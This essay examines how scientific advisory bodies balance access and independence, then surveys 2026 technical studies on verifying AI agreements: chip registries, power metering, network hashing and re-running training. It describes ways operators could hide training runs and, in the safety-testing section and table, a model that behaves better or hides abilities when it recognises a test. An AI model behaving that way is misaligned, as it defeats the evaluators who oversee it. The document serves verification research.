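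By the early 1960s, the Foreign Office and the Ministry of Defence both considered Pugwash respectable. Kraft and Sachse regard the 1960 Moscow conference as very important in this change. After it, Western governments began to send their own advisers and defence intellectuals. The British participants came to include Cockcroft and Solly Zuckerman. Zuckerman, the Ministry of Defence's chief scientific adviser, wrote a report on Pugwash for the ministry in September 1961.

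British officials failed to replace the organiser but got people into the meetings. There is no good evidence on whether this changed what the other British delegates said. Their presence probably helped the founders' ideas reach ministers, since Zuckerman had many friends in government and Rotblat had few.

### What the money bought

Cyrus Eaton, the businessman who hosted the first Pugwash conference, paid for the first, second and fifth. An Austrian foundation paid for most of the third and fourth, which suited the Austrian government's plan to make the country a centre of nuclear diplomacy. In the 1960s the host country's science academy usually paid. Kraft and colleagues point out that in China, Czechoslovakia and West Germany the national scientific institutions also acted as go-betweens for scientists and their governments.

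A private sponsor can press for a conclusion as hard as a government can. In September 1959 Khrushchev called for universal disarmament at the United Nations, and Eaton, Pugwash's private sponsor, asked its Continuing Committee to endorse the proposal immediately. Eugene Rabinowitch, the committee's leading American, refused. He thought Pugwash could bring scientists from both sides together only if it avoided statements that seemed to support one side. The committee was already finding other money, which made it much easier to distance itself from Eaton in 1960.

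However, the American scientists gave up Eaton's sponsorship partly to look acceptable to other rich sponsors and to their own government, so the break did not simply free the scientists from outside pressure. Eaton's sympathy for the Soviet Union and attacks on American policy had made him notorious in the United States. The Ford Foundation had recently refused Pugwash a grant, partly because it found the organisation too political. The Soviet members of the committee argued for gentler treatment of Eaton.

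### Why a tied delegate can still be useful

In 1971 the political scientist Lawrence Scheinman doubted that Pugwash always counted as non-governmental, because communist countries sent official delegations. Its defenders can fairly reply that members' ties to government varied. Aleksandr Topchiev and Dmitri Skobeltsyn, two Soviet members of the Continuing Committee, had direct links to the Kremlin, while Rotblat and Rabinowitch were outsiders at home and had to rely on better-connected colleagues.

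Matthew Evangelista describes a "paradox of state strength", in which a centralised state controls its scientists more tightly, but the ones it trusts can reach the few people who make decisions. Scientists in a democracy can speak more freely but often find it harder to get anyone powerful to listen.

A delegate's lack of freedom can make his support better evidence of what his government would accept. Suppose Western scientists think there is a 20% chance that Moscow would accept automatic seismic stations on its territory. Suppose also that a Soviet delegate tied to his government would support the idea 80% of the time if Moscow was willing and only 5% of the time if it was not. His support should raise their estimate to 80% (0.16 ÷ 0.20). A completely free scientist, judging the idea only on its technical merits, would be equally likely to support it in either case, so his support would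 leave the estimate at 20%.

By this reasoning, the three Soviet signatures on the black-box proposal of 1962 were valuable because the signers were not free. But a government that understands this can let its delegates support plans it does not intend to accept. If a delegate would sign 80% of the time when Moscow was willing and 40% of the time when it was not, his signature would raise the estimated chance that Moscow was willing from 20% to only about 33% (0.16 ÷ 0.48).

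Delegates chosen by a state are a fairly good source on what their government might accept but a poor one on what it has done, as the Sverdlovsk affair showed. Negotiators need to know both, so they should probably ask other people about the government's past conduct.

### Advisers who disagreed in public

Democracies also punish dissent, usually by no longer asking the dissenters for advice. Eisenhower created the President's Science Advisory Committee in 1957, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. Most of its members were university scientists with security clearances, and the president's science adviser chaired it, so it had about as much access as outsiders can get. In 1958 its advice helped persuade Eisenhower that a nuclear test ban would be in America's interest.

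Members of the President's Science Advisory Committee could tell a president privately that he was wrong, but they were less free to disagree with him in public. In 1969 Richard Garwin, a physicist on the committee, led a panel that advised the Nixon administration to stop funding a supersonic airliner. The White House kept the panel's report secret and continued to ask Congress for the money. Garwin testified against the aircraft in 1970, using only public information, and Congress ended the funding in March 1971. The report was not released until that August, after a lawsuit. Several former members, including Jerome Wiesner, had also campaigned against Nixon's missile defence system.

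Nixon abolished the committee in January 1973. The dissent very likely contributed to his decision, though it may not have been the only reason. Officially he was reducing the White House staff, and he had already been listening to the committee less.

Garwin was probably right to testify, because Congress was about to spend a large sum without knowing what the government's own experts thought. But the White House then lost a source of independent advice on everything else, including arms control. An adviser considering whether to go public has to weigh the current issue against all the later ones on which the government may no longer consult them.

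In 2002, JASON lost a long-standing sponsor because it insisted on choosing its own members. JASON is a group of a few dozen academic scientists, many of them physicists, who have studied secret defence problems for the US government since 1960. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) wanted the group to accept three people the agency had picked, and ended JASON's contract when the group refused. Within months another Pentagon office took over the sponsorship, and JASON continued to choose its own members.

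DARPA reasonably complained that a group dominated by physicists had failed to adapt to newer subjects such as computing. People who choose their own colleagues may well choose people like themselves. But a sponsor with the power to add three members could use it again before a study that might embarrass it. A fairer arrangement might let the sponsor name the missing subjects and let the group choose the people.

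In 1995 the government asked JASON whether the United States could keep its nuclear weapons reliable without test explosions. JASON's members, who had access to secret data on the weapons, concluded that it could. That August President Clinton decided to seek a ban on all nuclear explosions, however small. The directors of the weapons laboratories also influenced his decision by agreeing to support a ban in return for a well-funded research programme. But few other groups could have reassured Clinton as JASON did, because the laboratories had the same data but also an interest in further testing, and the campaigners for a ban had no secret data.

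### Inspectors and intelligence agencies

Inspectors also need secret information, and the agencies that supply it may want something in return. In 1991 the Security Council set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Governments lent UNSCOM most of its inspectors and continued to pay their salaries. They also gave it intelligence, including photographs from American U-2 aircraft.

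This help was valuable in 1995, when the inspectors used information about Iraq's large imports of bacterial growth medium to challenge its claim that it had made no biological weapons agents. That July, Iraq admitted that it had made them.

UNSCOM also wanted to know how Iraq was hiding documents and equipment, so it began to intercept the communications of the security units it suspected of moving them. The same units guarded Saddam Hussein, so recordings that helped inspectors find hidden documents could also help a foreign air force find him.

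In early 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's operations to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications for its own purposes. Reportedly, some of the equipment was inside UNSCOM's remote monitoring camera system, and the commission's leaders did not know. The inspectors had left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes whose targets included the security organisations that UNSCOM had been studying.

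Iraq never let UNSCOM back in, and UN disarmament inspections there stopped for almost four years. Iraq had called the inspectors spies for years, and the reports of spying made that accusation believable to other governments and made UNSCOM much harder to defend in the Security Council. The spying can't have been the original reason for Iraq's obstruction, which began in 1991.

The Security Council created a replacement, UNMOVIC, in December 1999. Its inspectors were UN employees paid from Iraqi oil revenue. Its chairman, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but would not trade information in return. The inspectors entered Iraq in November 2002 and carried out more than 700 inspections in under four months. Blix reported many unanswered questions but no stockpiles, while the American and British governments insisted that Iraq had them. After the invasion, American investigators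 found no stockpiles either.

UNMOVIC was independent enough to report findings that two powerful members of the Security Council did not want, but those findings did not prevent the war. It is less clear that the new rules restored access, because Iraq admitted the inspectors under threat of invasion.

### Who approves the words

A group that only reviews published research does not need access to missile bases, but governments still decide how seriously to take its work. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives governments a large say over its wording, while the International AI Safety Report, which began after a 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park in Britain, gives them very little.

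Governments and other organisations nominate IPCC authors, and a bureau elected by the governments selects them. The authors write a long report and a short summary for policymakers. Government delegates must then agree on each line of the summary by consensus. The authors attend and can object to changes that contradict the full report.

Consensus among the IPCC's 195 member governments is hard to reach. If each had only a 1% chance of objecting to a sentence, independently of the others, the sentence would escape objection just 14% of the time (0.99¹⁹⁵). In practice, governments object in blocs, and delegates can usually find other wording. Still, statements about what particular groups of countries have done or should do are very hard to get approved. In 2014 Robert Stavins, a lead author, complained that governments had removed almost three-quarters of the summary's text on international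 cooperation. Few ministers read the full report, where the underlying chapter remained.

In return, every government has accepted every sentence of the summary. This should make it harder to reject the science later, though some have tried. In October 2018 governments approved a summary on limiting global warming to 1.5°C. Two months later the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let a UN climate conference "welcome" the report.

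The UK government said that the AI report's principles drew on the best practice of bodies such as the IPCC, but the report did not adopt the IPCC's line-by-line approval. Governments nominate members of an advisory panel. Under the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety Principles and Procedures*, the chair and secretariat try to get the panel to agree, and the chair decides if it cannot. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that the panel gave "technical feedback only" and that the chair and the independent writers had full discretion over the content.

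Some nominees work for the governments that nominated them. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) lists nominees for the previous edition, including Canada's chief science adviser, a representative of the European AI Office, and university professors. Nominees can't veto sentences in the report. If they could, their government jobs would be a serious concern.

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members the following February, over American objections. The members serve in a personal capacity, and governments control who is appointed but do not approve the text. *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), a proposal from Oxford, had suggested a compromise to win political support. Under it, an advisory council could have changed the report's wording if two-thirds of its members agreed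 to each amendment, and the same majority could have approved the final version if consensus failed. No single government could then have deleted a sentence or blocked the report, though a large bloc could have.

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report 2026 | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Bureau picks authors from nominations | Independent writers under a chair; governments nominate advisers | Secretary-General proposes members; General Assembly appoints them |
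| Evidence | Mainly published research | Existing research | Existing research |
| Text | Governments approve the summary line by line | Chair has the final say | Panel writes its own report |

### What a sponsor can still influence

A sponsor can influence a report without controlling its text. The British government commissioned the AI report, and its AI Security Institute provides much of the secretariat. The UK government (2025) said this arrangement would last until the report has a suitable long-term international home. The secretariat collects the panel's comments and coordinates the edits. Its staff can't overrule the chair, but whoever summarises comments from more than 30 governments and organisations can influence which ones a busy writer notices.

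The sponsor may also influence which questions the report covers, and a reader who checks only who controlled the text could miss this. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, but the 2026 edition left them out to focus on risks from the most capable systems. Bengio and colleagues say they narrowed the scope after extensive consultation and that this avoids overlap with the UN panel. The change also resembles one at the British institute, which replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025, when the government said the institute would not focus on bias. There is no evidence that the British government dictated the report's scope, and the stated reasons are sensible.

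The writers' freedom also has a drawback, because no government has accepted any sentence of the AI report. According to its disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it, or even those of the chair. It makes no policy recommendations. It lists China among the countries that nominated panel members, but not the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based. The United States gave up little formal power by staying out, since a nominee could not have blocked anything, but its absence deprived the report of a route to the government whose cooperation an AI agreement would need most.

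Line-by-line approval by governments would not obviously be better for an assessment of AI. A climate report can take years to write and still be mostly relevant when it appears, while evidence about AI goes out of date in months. Governments would also find it easier to remove a sentence about their own companies or armed forces than to rebut it. They will have to approve every word of a commitment anyway, so it seems sensible to let scientists finish their account of the evidence first and to negotiate the wording of the commitment in a separate document.

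### How much access is worth

The usual view that experts must choose between access and independence holds mostly for secrets and public dissent, and much less for who selects the experts. Scientists who have seen secret data cannot publish it to prove their point, and advisers who criticise a president in public may lose access to him. But JASON had both secret data and the right to choose its own members, and UNMOVIC used intelligence without giving any away.

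Scientists who are independent of one government can still depend on another. The NRDC seismologists in Kazakhstan used private American money and did not need Washington's approval for their conclusions, but they had to turn off their instruments when their Soviet hosts told them to.

An expert without access to government may be independent but have no influence. Suppose an insider has a 50% chance of getting a minister's attention and softens an unwelcome finding 40% of the time, while an outsider has a 10% chance of getting attention and never softens the finding. The minister then hears the full finding from the insider 30% of the time (0.5 × 0.6) and from the outsider 10% of the time. On these invented figures, the insider is more useful for persuading the minister.

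An insider's reassurance that a detector works, or that a laboratory is harmless, is worth much less to a rival government, which knows that insiders sometimes soften their findings but cannot tell when. A verifiable commitment needs experts whom their own leaders will listen to and whose findings the other side will believe. One person rarely meets both requirements well, which is a good reason to include insiders in the dialogue and let outsiders repeat their measurements.

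### Safeguards and whether they work

Mixed funding has the best record of keeping groups independent. Pugwash could leave Eaton, and JASON could refuse DARPA, because each had other possible sponsors. When the Pentagon dropped JASON again in 2019, the agency that maintains American nuclear weapons kept it going. A second sponsor therefore seems to protect a group against the first. It offers no protection when all the sponsors want the same thing, and every sponsor that rescued JASON was part of the US government.

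Disclosing conflicts of interest is easy and popular. The IPCC adopted a conflict-of-interest policy in 2011, after an outside review, and members of the UN panel on AI must declare their interests. It is less clear whether disclosure improves advice. In an experiment published in 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to guess the value of coins in a jar, with help from an adviser. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. When those advisers had to reveal this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. Scientists with reputations to protect may behave better than paid volunteers, but the result suggests that disclosure works best when readers can check the advice for themselves.

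Publishing dissent keeps a disagreement visible when a sponsor or a majority loses the argument. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), the report can include panel members' dissenting views. In the interim edition of May 2024, the Irish nominee objected that the language could make humanity's outlook seem bleak whatever anyone did. Readers could see that he objected to the tone and not the evidence. Too much dissent leaves diplomats with nothing to use, as in 1959, when the American, British and Soviet seismologists ended with three separate statements. Nobody seems to have tested whether including dissent makes readers trust a report more, or whether it should.

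Joint authorship between rivals goes further, because each side has to accept the data before either can publish. The 1994 paper on Sverdlovsk had Russian co-authors, including one of the doctors who had presented the tainted-meat account, so Moscow could not easily dismiss it as American propaganda. A joint text shows that scientists from both sides were willing to sign it, but its measurements can still be wrong. New data undermined the figures in the Conference of Experts' 1958 joint report within months.

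The 2026 AI report has few Chinese contributors. Bengio and colleagues list two professors from Tsinghua University in Beijing among the senior advisers, who review drafts, and one member of the Chinese organisation Concordia AI in the writing group. Most of the other writers work at Western institutions.

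## What technical studies say could be checked in an AI agreement

Outsiders can repeat an insider's measurements only if the agreement limits something outsiders can measure. Most of the technical work on verifying AI agreements is recent, and in 2026 several teams tested their methods on real chips. Their results are encouraging for verifying promises about hardware, but much weaker for promises about how AI systems behave or how armed forces use them.

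| Commitment | Evidence an outsider needs | Proposed method | Readiness in 2026 | Easiest evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declare chips and data centres | Where the chips are and who owns them | Sales records, satellite images, site visits | Usable now for large sites | Many small sites |
| Limit large training runs | How much computation ran, and for what purpose | Power meters, network devices, re-running sampled steps | Small prototypes and simulations | Undeclared chips, or training disguised as ordinary use |
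| Test models before release | Which model took which test, and how it did | Sealed computing environments | Hardware exists, but not for the largest models | A model that behaves better when it recognises a test |
| Report serious incidents | A complete list of incidents | Shared reports, compared with other sources | Filing is checkable, completeness is not | Silence |
| Keep humans in control of military decisions | Who decided, how quickly and on what information | Declarations and exercises | No known method | Routine approval of whatever the software recommends |

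### The size of a large training run

Developers train an AI model by repeatedly adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The usual measure of this work is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 chips for 90 days (7,776,000 seconds), and each chip has a top speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. If the chips average 40% of their top speed, the total is:

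100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

An inspector could count the chips, look up their top speed and establish how long they ran. The 40% utilization rate is much harder to check. At 30% the total would be 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and at 50% it would be 3.9 × 10²⁶.

The European Union's AI Act sets extra requirements for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and this run would use about 30 times that threshold. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the EU, American and British approaches have all relied on developers to report their own figures. None has an independent technical way to check them.

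To check the developer's claim, inspectors would need to know where the chips are, whether they are training a model, and how much computation they have done.

### Chip records, satellites and site visits

Advanced chips are physical objects that very few companies can make. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, three companies make the fast memory, and TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors. A registry could therefore follow each new chip from the factory to a declared data centre.

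Chips that companies have already sold are harder to trace. Using data from the research organisation Epoch AI, Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner, but have found the buildings that house only about 15%. They expect that with more work researchers would trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. A million chips would still be enough for ten runs of the size above.

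Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip) draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look unusual on such a small building. One automatic classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. The sample was small, and intelligence agencies may do better.

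Inspections can confirm which chips are at a site. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates on-site inspection as established but invasive, and remote video inspection as nearly as well established and invasive mainly during setup. Inspectors could check a random sample instead of every chip. If an operator had secretly moved 5% of its declared chips elsewhere, checking 60 serial numbers at random would reveal at least one missing chip about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰).

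Between visits, timed signals could help to verify where chips are. A trusted server sends a chip a coded question and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

Together, these methods could show that 100,000 chips are in the declared building. They would not show what the chips are computing.

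### Measuring the current to a single chip

A company uses the same chips to train a model and to run it for customers (inference). The chips calculate the model's answers in both cases, but during training they also work out how to improve the model's weights and then update them. The update mostly moves data in and out of memory, so the chips briefly draw noticeably less power.

For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, including for models that were not in its training data.

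The researchers then tried to disguise training in four ways, and tested each disguise with a classifier trained on the other three. The classifier caught at least 99% of training under three of the disguises. The fourth disguise updated only a small add-on to the model and mixed these updates with a lot of ordinary inference. The classifier caught it only 48–88% of the time. Adding a rule to detect the dip in power raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%.

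Chips already report their power use and activity, and this data would be much cheaper to collect. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested whether it can reveal hidden training, using 93 kinds of training, 59 of them disguised. According to Gargiulo and Kulp, accuracy averaged 98% but fell to 43% for the hardest disguise. The bigger problem is that the operator's own software reads these figures, so a dishonest operator could submit old figures in place of current ones.

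A classifier may fail against a disguise its designers did not anticipate. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, avoided this by recording only permitted work and flagging anything that looked different. On one H200 GPU, the method caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

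The weak point is the recording of permitted work, which inspectors have to make on the operator's chip. When Kimpson added 18 five-second windows of training (a minute and a half) to the 340 windows used to set the alarm threshold, the detector missed all training that used one of the disguises. It still flagged undisguised training more than 99% of the time, so there was no sign of a fault. Kimpson did not test an operator who studies the detector and adjusts the disguise.

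False alarms would also be a problem at full scale. One alarm every 8.8 hours on each of 100,000 chips is about 11,000 alarms an hour. The 8.8-hour rate is unreliable because it comes from a single alarm, and inspectors would probably monitor only a sample of chips, but at that rate even 1,000 chips would produce more than 100 alarms an hour. The test model, with 168 million weights, was also far smaller than the models an agreement would cover.

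### Metering a whole data centre

A meter on the building's main supply would be easier to install and guard than thousands of probes. When thousands of chips train one model, they compute together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the whole site's power use rises and falls with this cycle.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that follows this rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. In a simulation with two meter readings a second, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false-alarm rate. Other equipment with a similar rhythm would also set off the alarm.

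The best disguise was to vary the amount of work in each cycle drastically. This hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute periods, but a day of monitoring still caught at least 87% of runs. A day has 288 such periods, so if detections were independent, monitoring would catch practically every run. The 87% figure partly reflects a stricter alarm threshold, but it also suggests that a run that escapes detection in one period is more likely to escape in the next.

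Extreme variation also makes the model learn less efficiently. In small experiments, reaching the same result took 93–267% more computation. If this held at full scale, the 90-day run would take 174 to 330 days, which would give inspectors much longer to find it.

It is harder to work out how much computation took place, because the energy each operation uses varies with the number format, the chip's voltage and even the numbers it multiplies. Suppose 100 units of declared work could plausibly use anything from 100 to 150 joules. If an operator does that work with 100 joules, and hidden work uses half a joule per unit, the operator can do 100 hidden units as well without exceeding 150 joules.

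In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used measurements from Nvidia A100 chips to estimate how much hidden work a power meter could miss. In the worst case, the meter alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work may use a faster number format. This worst case may be impossible to achieve, but the researchers constructed a schedule that could hide at least 41%. The 116% limit fell to 5.9% if inspectors could also re-run the declared work under the same conditions and other restrictions applied.

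In the worked example, the machine's capacity over 90 days is 7.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the A100 results carried over, the operator could hide 41% of this, or 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, enough for a second run as large as the declared one. Even 5.9% would be 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than four times the EU threshold. Power meters are therefore much better at detecting training than at measuring how much computation it uses.

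### Devices on the chips and the network

The most direct answer would be a tamper-proof counter on each chip. Current chips have counters, but their makers built them to find faults, and the operator can access them through firmware. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure counters, and another four years to get them into wide enough use. Ansari also compared 20 proposed hardware mechanisms and found that those a treaty would need most were the least developed.

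Network devices might arrive sooner. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose putting one on every cable that connects a data centre to the outside world. It would work roughly like this:

1. The device computes a hash of each message. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters the message.
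2. The device sends only the hashes to the inspectors. A splitter in the optical cable lets the operator check that nothing else is leaving.
3. The operator stores the original messages.
4. Inspectors later choose some hashes at random, and the operator takes the matching messages to a secure facility.
5. The facility repeats the computation and checks that the declared model really produced those outputs, without showing the contents to the inspectors.

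If the operator has misreported one record in 1,000, then 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one misreported record. The number of checks needed does not depend on how much traffic the site handles.

Nobody has built the device yet. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The device would stop an operator from sending a secret model out by cable, but not from training one. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about two terabytes. That fits on a pocket-sized drive, so guards would have to search people as well as monitor cables.

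### Re-running part of the training

Inspectors can also repeat a sample of the declared work. The developer saves the state of the model at intervals, along with a record of the data, and gives the inspectors a hash of everything. The inspectors choose which steps to repeat only after they receive the hash. They load the saved state, run the same data and compare the results.

The comparison is difficult because computers round their results, so the order of addition can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two fours first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Different chips add in different orders, so a repeated computation rarely matches the original exactly, even when nobody has cheated. An inspector who accepts small differences could miss cheating that stays within that tolerance. *OVIG* (2026)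 concludes that exact repetition is difficult to use in training optimised for speed, and that the cryptographic alternatives still require too much computation for routine use on large models.

Engineers at the company Gensyn report in *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) that they made training exactly repeatable on a small scale. They trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters while forcing every chip to add numbers in the same order. Anyone can repeat any step on a single machine, even one from a different manufacturer, and get an identical result. The method is somewhat slower, and the company published all its data, which no leading developer would want to do.

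*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that keeps more of the training private. It takes a quick fingerprint of the weights at every update and repeats a few randomly chosen updates. For a model with two billion parameters, this added at most 19% to the training time and 11% to the memory. The practical version depends on a disguised program and assumes that the developer can't copy or alter it. That is a lot to assume about a government, though it may be reasonable for an academic competition.

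Smaller jobs are easier to check. In *ReplayAudit* (2026), a verifier picked ten steps from a six-minute job that adapted a seven-billion-parameter model. The first seven passed. The verifier rejected the eighth and stopped, having re-run 34 steps in all.

Suppose the 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP run has 100,000 steps and the developer has falsified 1% of them. Repeating 300 random steps would catch this about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) and take about 9 × 10²³ FLOP, or nearly a month on 1,000 trusted chips. An agreement would therefore need its own small data centre, which both sides would have to trust.

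Repeating training steps shows that the declared training took place, but it cannot reveal a second run that the developer never recorded. Power meters can show undeclared activity, so the two methods are much more useful together. This is partly why the worst-case figure in the A100 study fell from 116% to 5.9% when inspectors could also re-run the work.

### Splitting the run across sites

A developer could spread the 100,000 chips across many buildings instead of putting them in one. More buildings give inspectors more chances to find something, but each one is harder to find. The table below uses invented detection probabilities for each site and assumes that detections are independent.

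| Sites | Chips at each | Power at each | Chance of finding a given site | Chance of finding at least one | Share of the run at one site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 100 MW | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 10 MW | 50% | 99.9% | 10% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1 MW | 1% | 63% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 MW | 0.01% | 10% | 0.1% |

On these figures, splitting the run into ten parts makes discovery more likely, but splitting it into a thousand makes discovery unlikely. Inspectors who did find one of the thousand sites would find only 100 chips in a shipping container, and would still have to show that the site was part of something larger. Koopmanschap and Barten give estimates that imply there are between about 1,300 and 30,000 data centres of at least 1 megawatt worldwide. If inspectors wrongly suspected 1% of 30,000 innocent sites, they would have 300 false leads.

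Splitting training between sites slows it down, because the sites must keep exchanging model updates over slow connections. This used to be a strong protection, but it is getting weaker. Ansari reports that start-ups have now trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. The largest models are much bigger, so the method may not yet work for them.

A developer could also split a run between declared sites so that each reports a total below the limit. This is easier to prevent if every site must register hashes of the weights it starts and finishes with, because inspectors can then see when one site started from another's final weights and add their totals together. Sites that train at the same time would also have to register the updates they exchange.

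Lower limits on training compute are easier for small sites to break. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would ban training above limits from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 chips would need about 290 days to reach the highest limit. A site with only 1,000 chips, which satellites would probably miss, could reach the lowest in 29 days.

### Why a fixed limit weakens

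Better algorithms let developers get the same result from less computation. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the amount needed for a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. Their 95% range was wide, from five to 14 months, and their data ended in 2023. The difference matters a great deal after only two years:

| Halving time | Compute needed two years later | Chips needed for 90 days |
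|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 30,500 |
| 8 months | 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 12,500 |
| 5 months | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,600 |

By then, a limit of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP would allow models far more capable than those it was meant to prevent. Governments could lower the limit every year, but they would then have to detect smaller training sites. Under the slow estimate, satellites could still find a site training a model as capable as those banned today. Under the fast estimate, that site would draw less than 4 megawatts, and satellites would probably miss it. Faster chips would make the site smaller still.

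Developers can also improve a model without a large new training run. Ansari lists four ways around a training limit: adapting an existing model, transferring abilities from a larger one, enlarging a model after training, and using more computation each time someone runs it. A limit on training would need separate rules for each of these, and the extra computation per use looks like ordinary customer activity to an inspector measuring power consumption.

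### Safety tests and incident reports

A promise to test models before release is attractive because it targets the danger more directly than a limit on computation. Inspectors would have to know that the tested model is the one the company later releases. They would also want to keep the test questions secret so the company cannot train the model on them. The company, in turn, would want to keep the model's weights secret.

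*Double Blind Evals* (2026) proposes keeping the company's model weights and the testers' questions secret by running the test in an enclave, a protected area of a chip that encrypts everything it holds in memory. The chip produces a signed report of exactly which software the enclave is running. The company and the testers each check this report before they hand over the weights or the questions, so neither has to trust the other about the software. A hash of the weights could then link the test result to the released model.

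Both sides have to trust the chip's manufacturer, which signs the report. This may be difficult for China if the manufacturer is American. Ansari also reports that researchers have repeatedly broken earlier enclaves, and that the enclaves on current AI chips do not yet cover work spread over many chips.

Even a secure test may give the wrong result. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) calls for tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested. Such a model may hide dangerous abilities or behave better than in normal use, whereas a uranium sample's isotopes do not change during an inspection. An enclave can prove that a model gave certain answers, but not that it would give the same ones elsewhere.

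Casper and Mindermann also recommend shared reporting of serious cyber incidents that involve AI. An outsider can easily check whether a country has submitted a report by a deadline, but would find it much harder to check whether the country has reported everything.

A method ecologists use to count animals would help a little to estimate how many incidents occur. Suppose a government reports 40 incidents, journalists and victims independently find 20, and eight are on both lists. The government has then reported 40% of the incidents that others found, which suggests that its 40 reports are about 40% of a true total of about 100. The estimate will be too low if the same conspicuous incidents tend to reach both lists. The method also cannot be used to count accidents that never leave a laboratory, because outsiders have no list of those.

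### Human control of military decisions

A government may promise that people, not software, will decide when to use certain weapons, as the American and Chinese presidents did for nuclear weapons in 2024. To verify that promise, an inspector would have to see how a military command system works in a crisis, which any government would be extremely reluctant to show a rival.

Access would not solve the problem either. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026), who work at an American national laboratory, compare checking AI systems with inspections under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Inspectors used a neutron detector to tell the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz find no comparable measurement that would reveal harmful behaviour in an AI system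 beforehand. Researchers are trying to explain what happens inside these systems, but their methods do not yet give evidence that all experts would accept.

The presence of a person is also weak evidence of human control. If software recommends 100 targets in an hour and an officer approves them all, the log will show 100 human decisions, averaging 36 seconds each, whether or not the officer thought carefully about them. A country could also pass an inspection and change the software the next day.

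Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for AI arms control and that confidence-building measures, such as rivals explaining their military AI policies to each other, are more realistic. These measures may reduce misunderstandings, but a rival has to take most of what it hears on trust, as Meselson did in Moscow.

### How far the nuclear comparison goes

People who think nuclear inspection methods could work for AI usually start with hardware. AI chips, like enriched uranium, come from a few very complicated plants, and large data centres are as hard to hide as large reactors. Ansari adds that nuclear inspectors have never needed perfect equipment. They use seals that reveal tampering, and AI inspectors could accept the same standard.

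The main objection is that the dangerous product of a data centre is a file, the model's weights. Anyone who obtains the weights can copy them in hours, whereas stolen plutonium cannot be copied. The usual reply is that an agreement can limit the training of new models, which requires many chips, instead of the possession of existing ones. This seems right, but such an agreement fails for any model whose weights someone publishes or steals.

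Chips also differ from weapons material because they have many legitimate uses. Undeclared weapons-grade uranium is suspicious in itself, but the same 10,000 chips could serve customers one day and train a banned model the next. The fermenters that troubled the biological weapons experts are a closer comparison than uranium when the question is how chips are being used.

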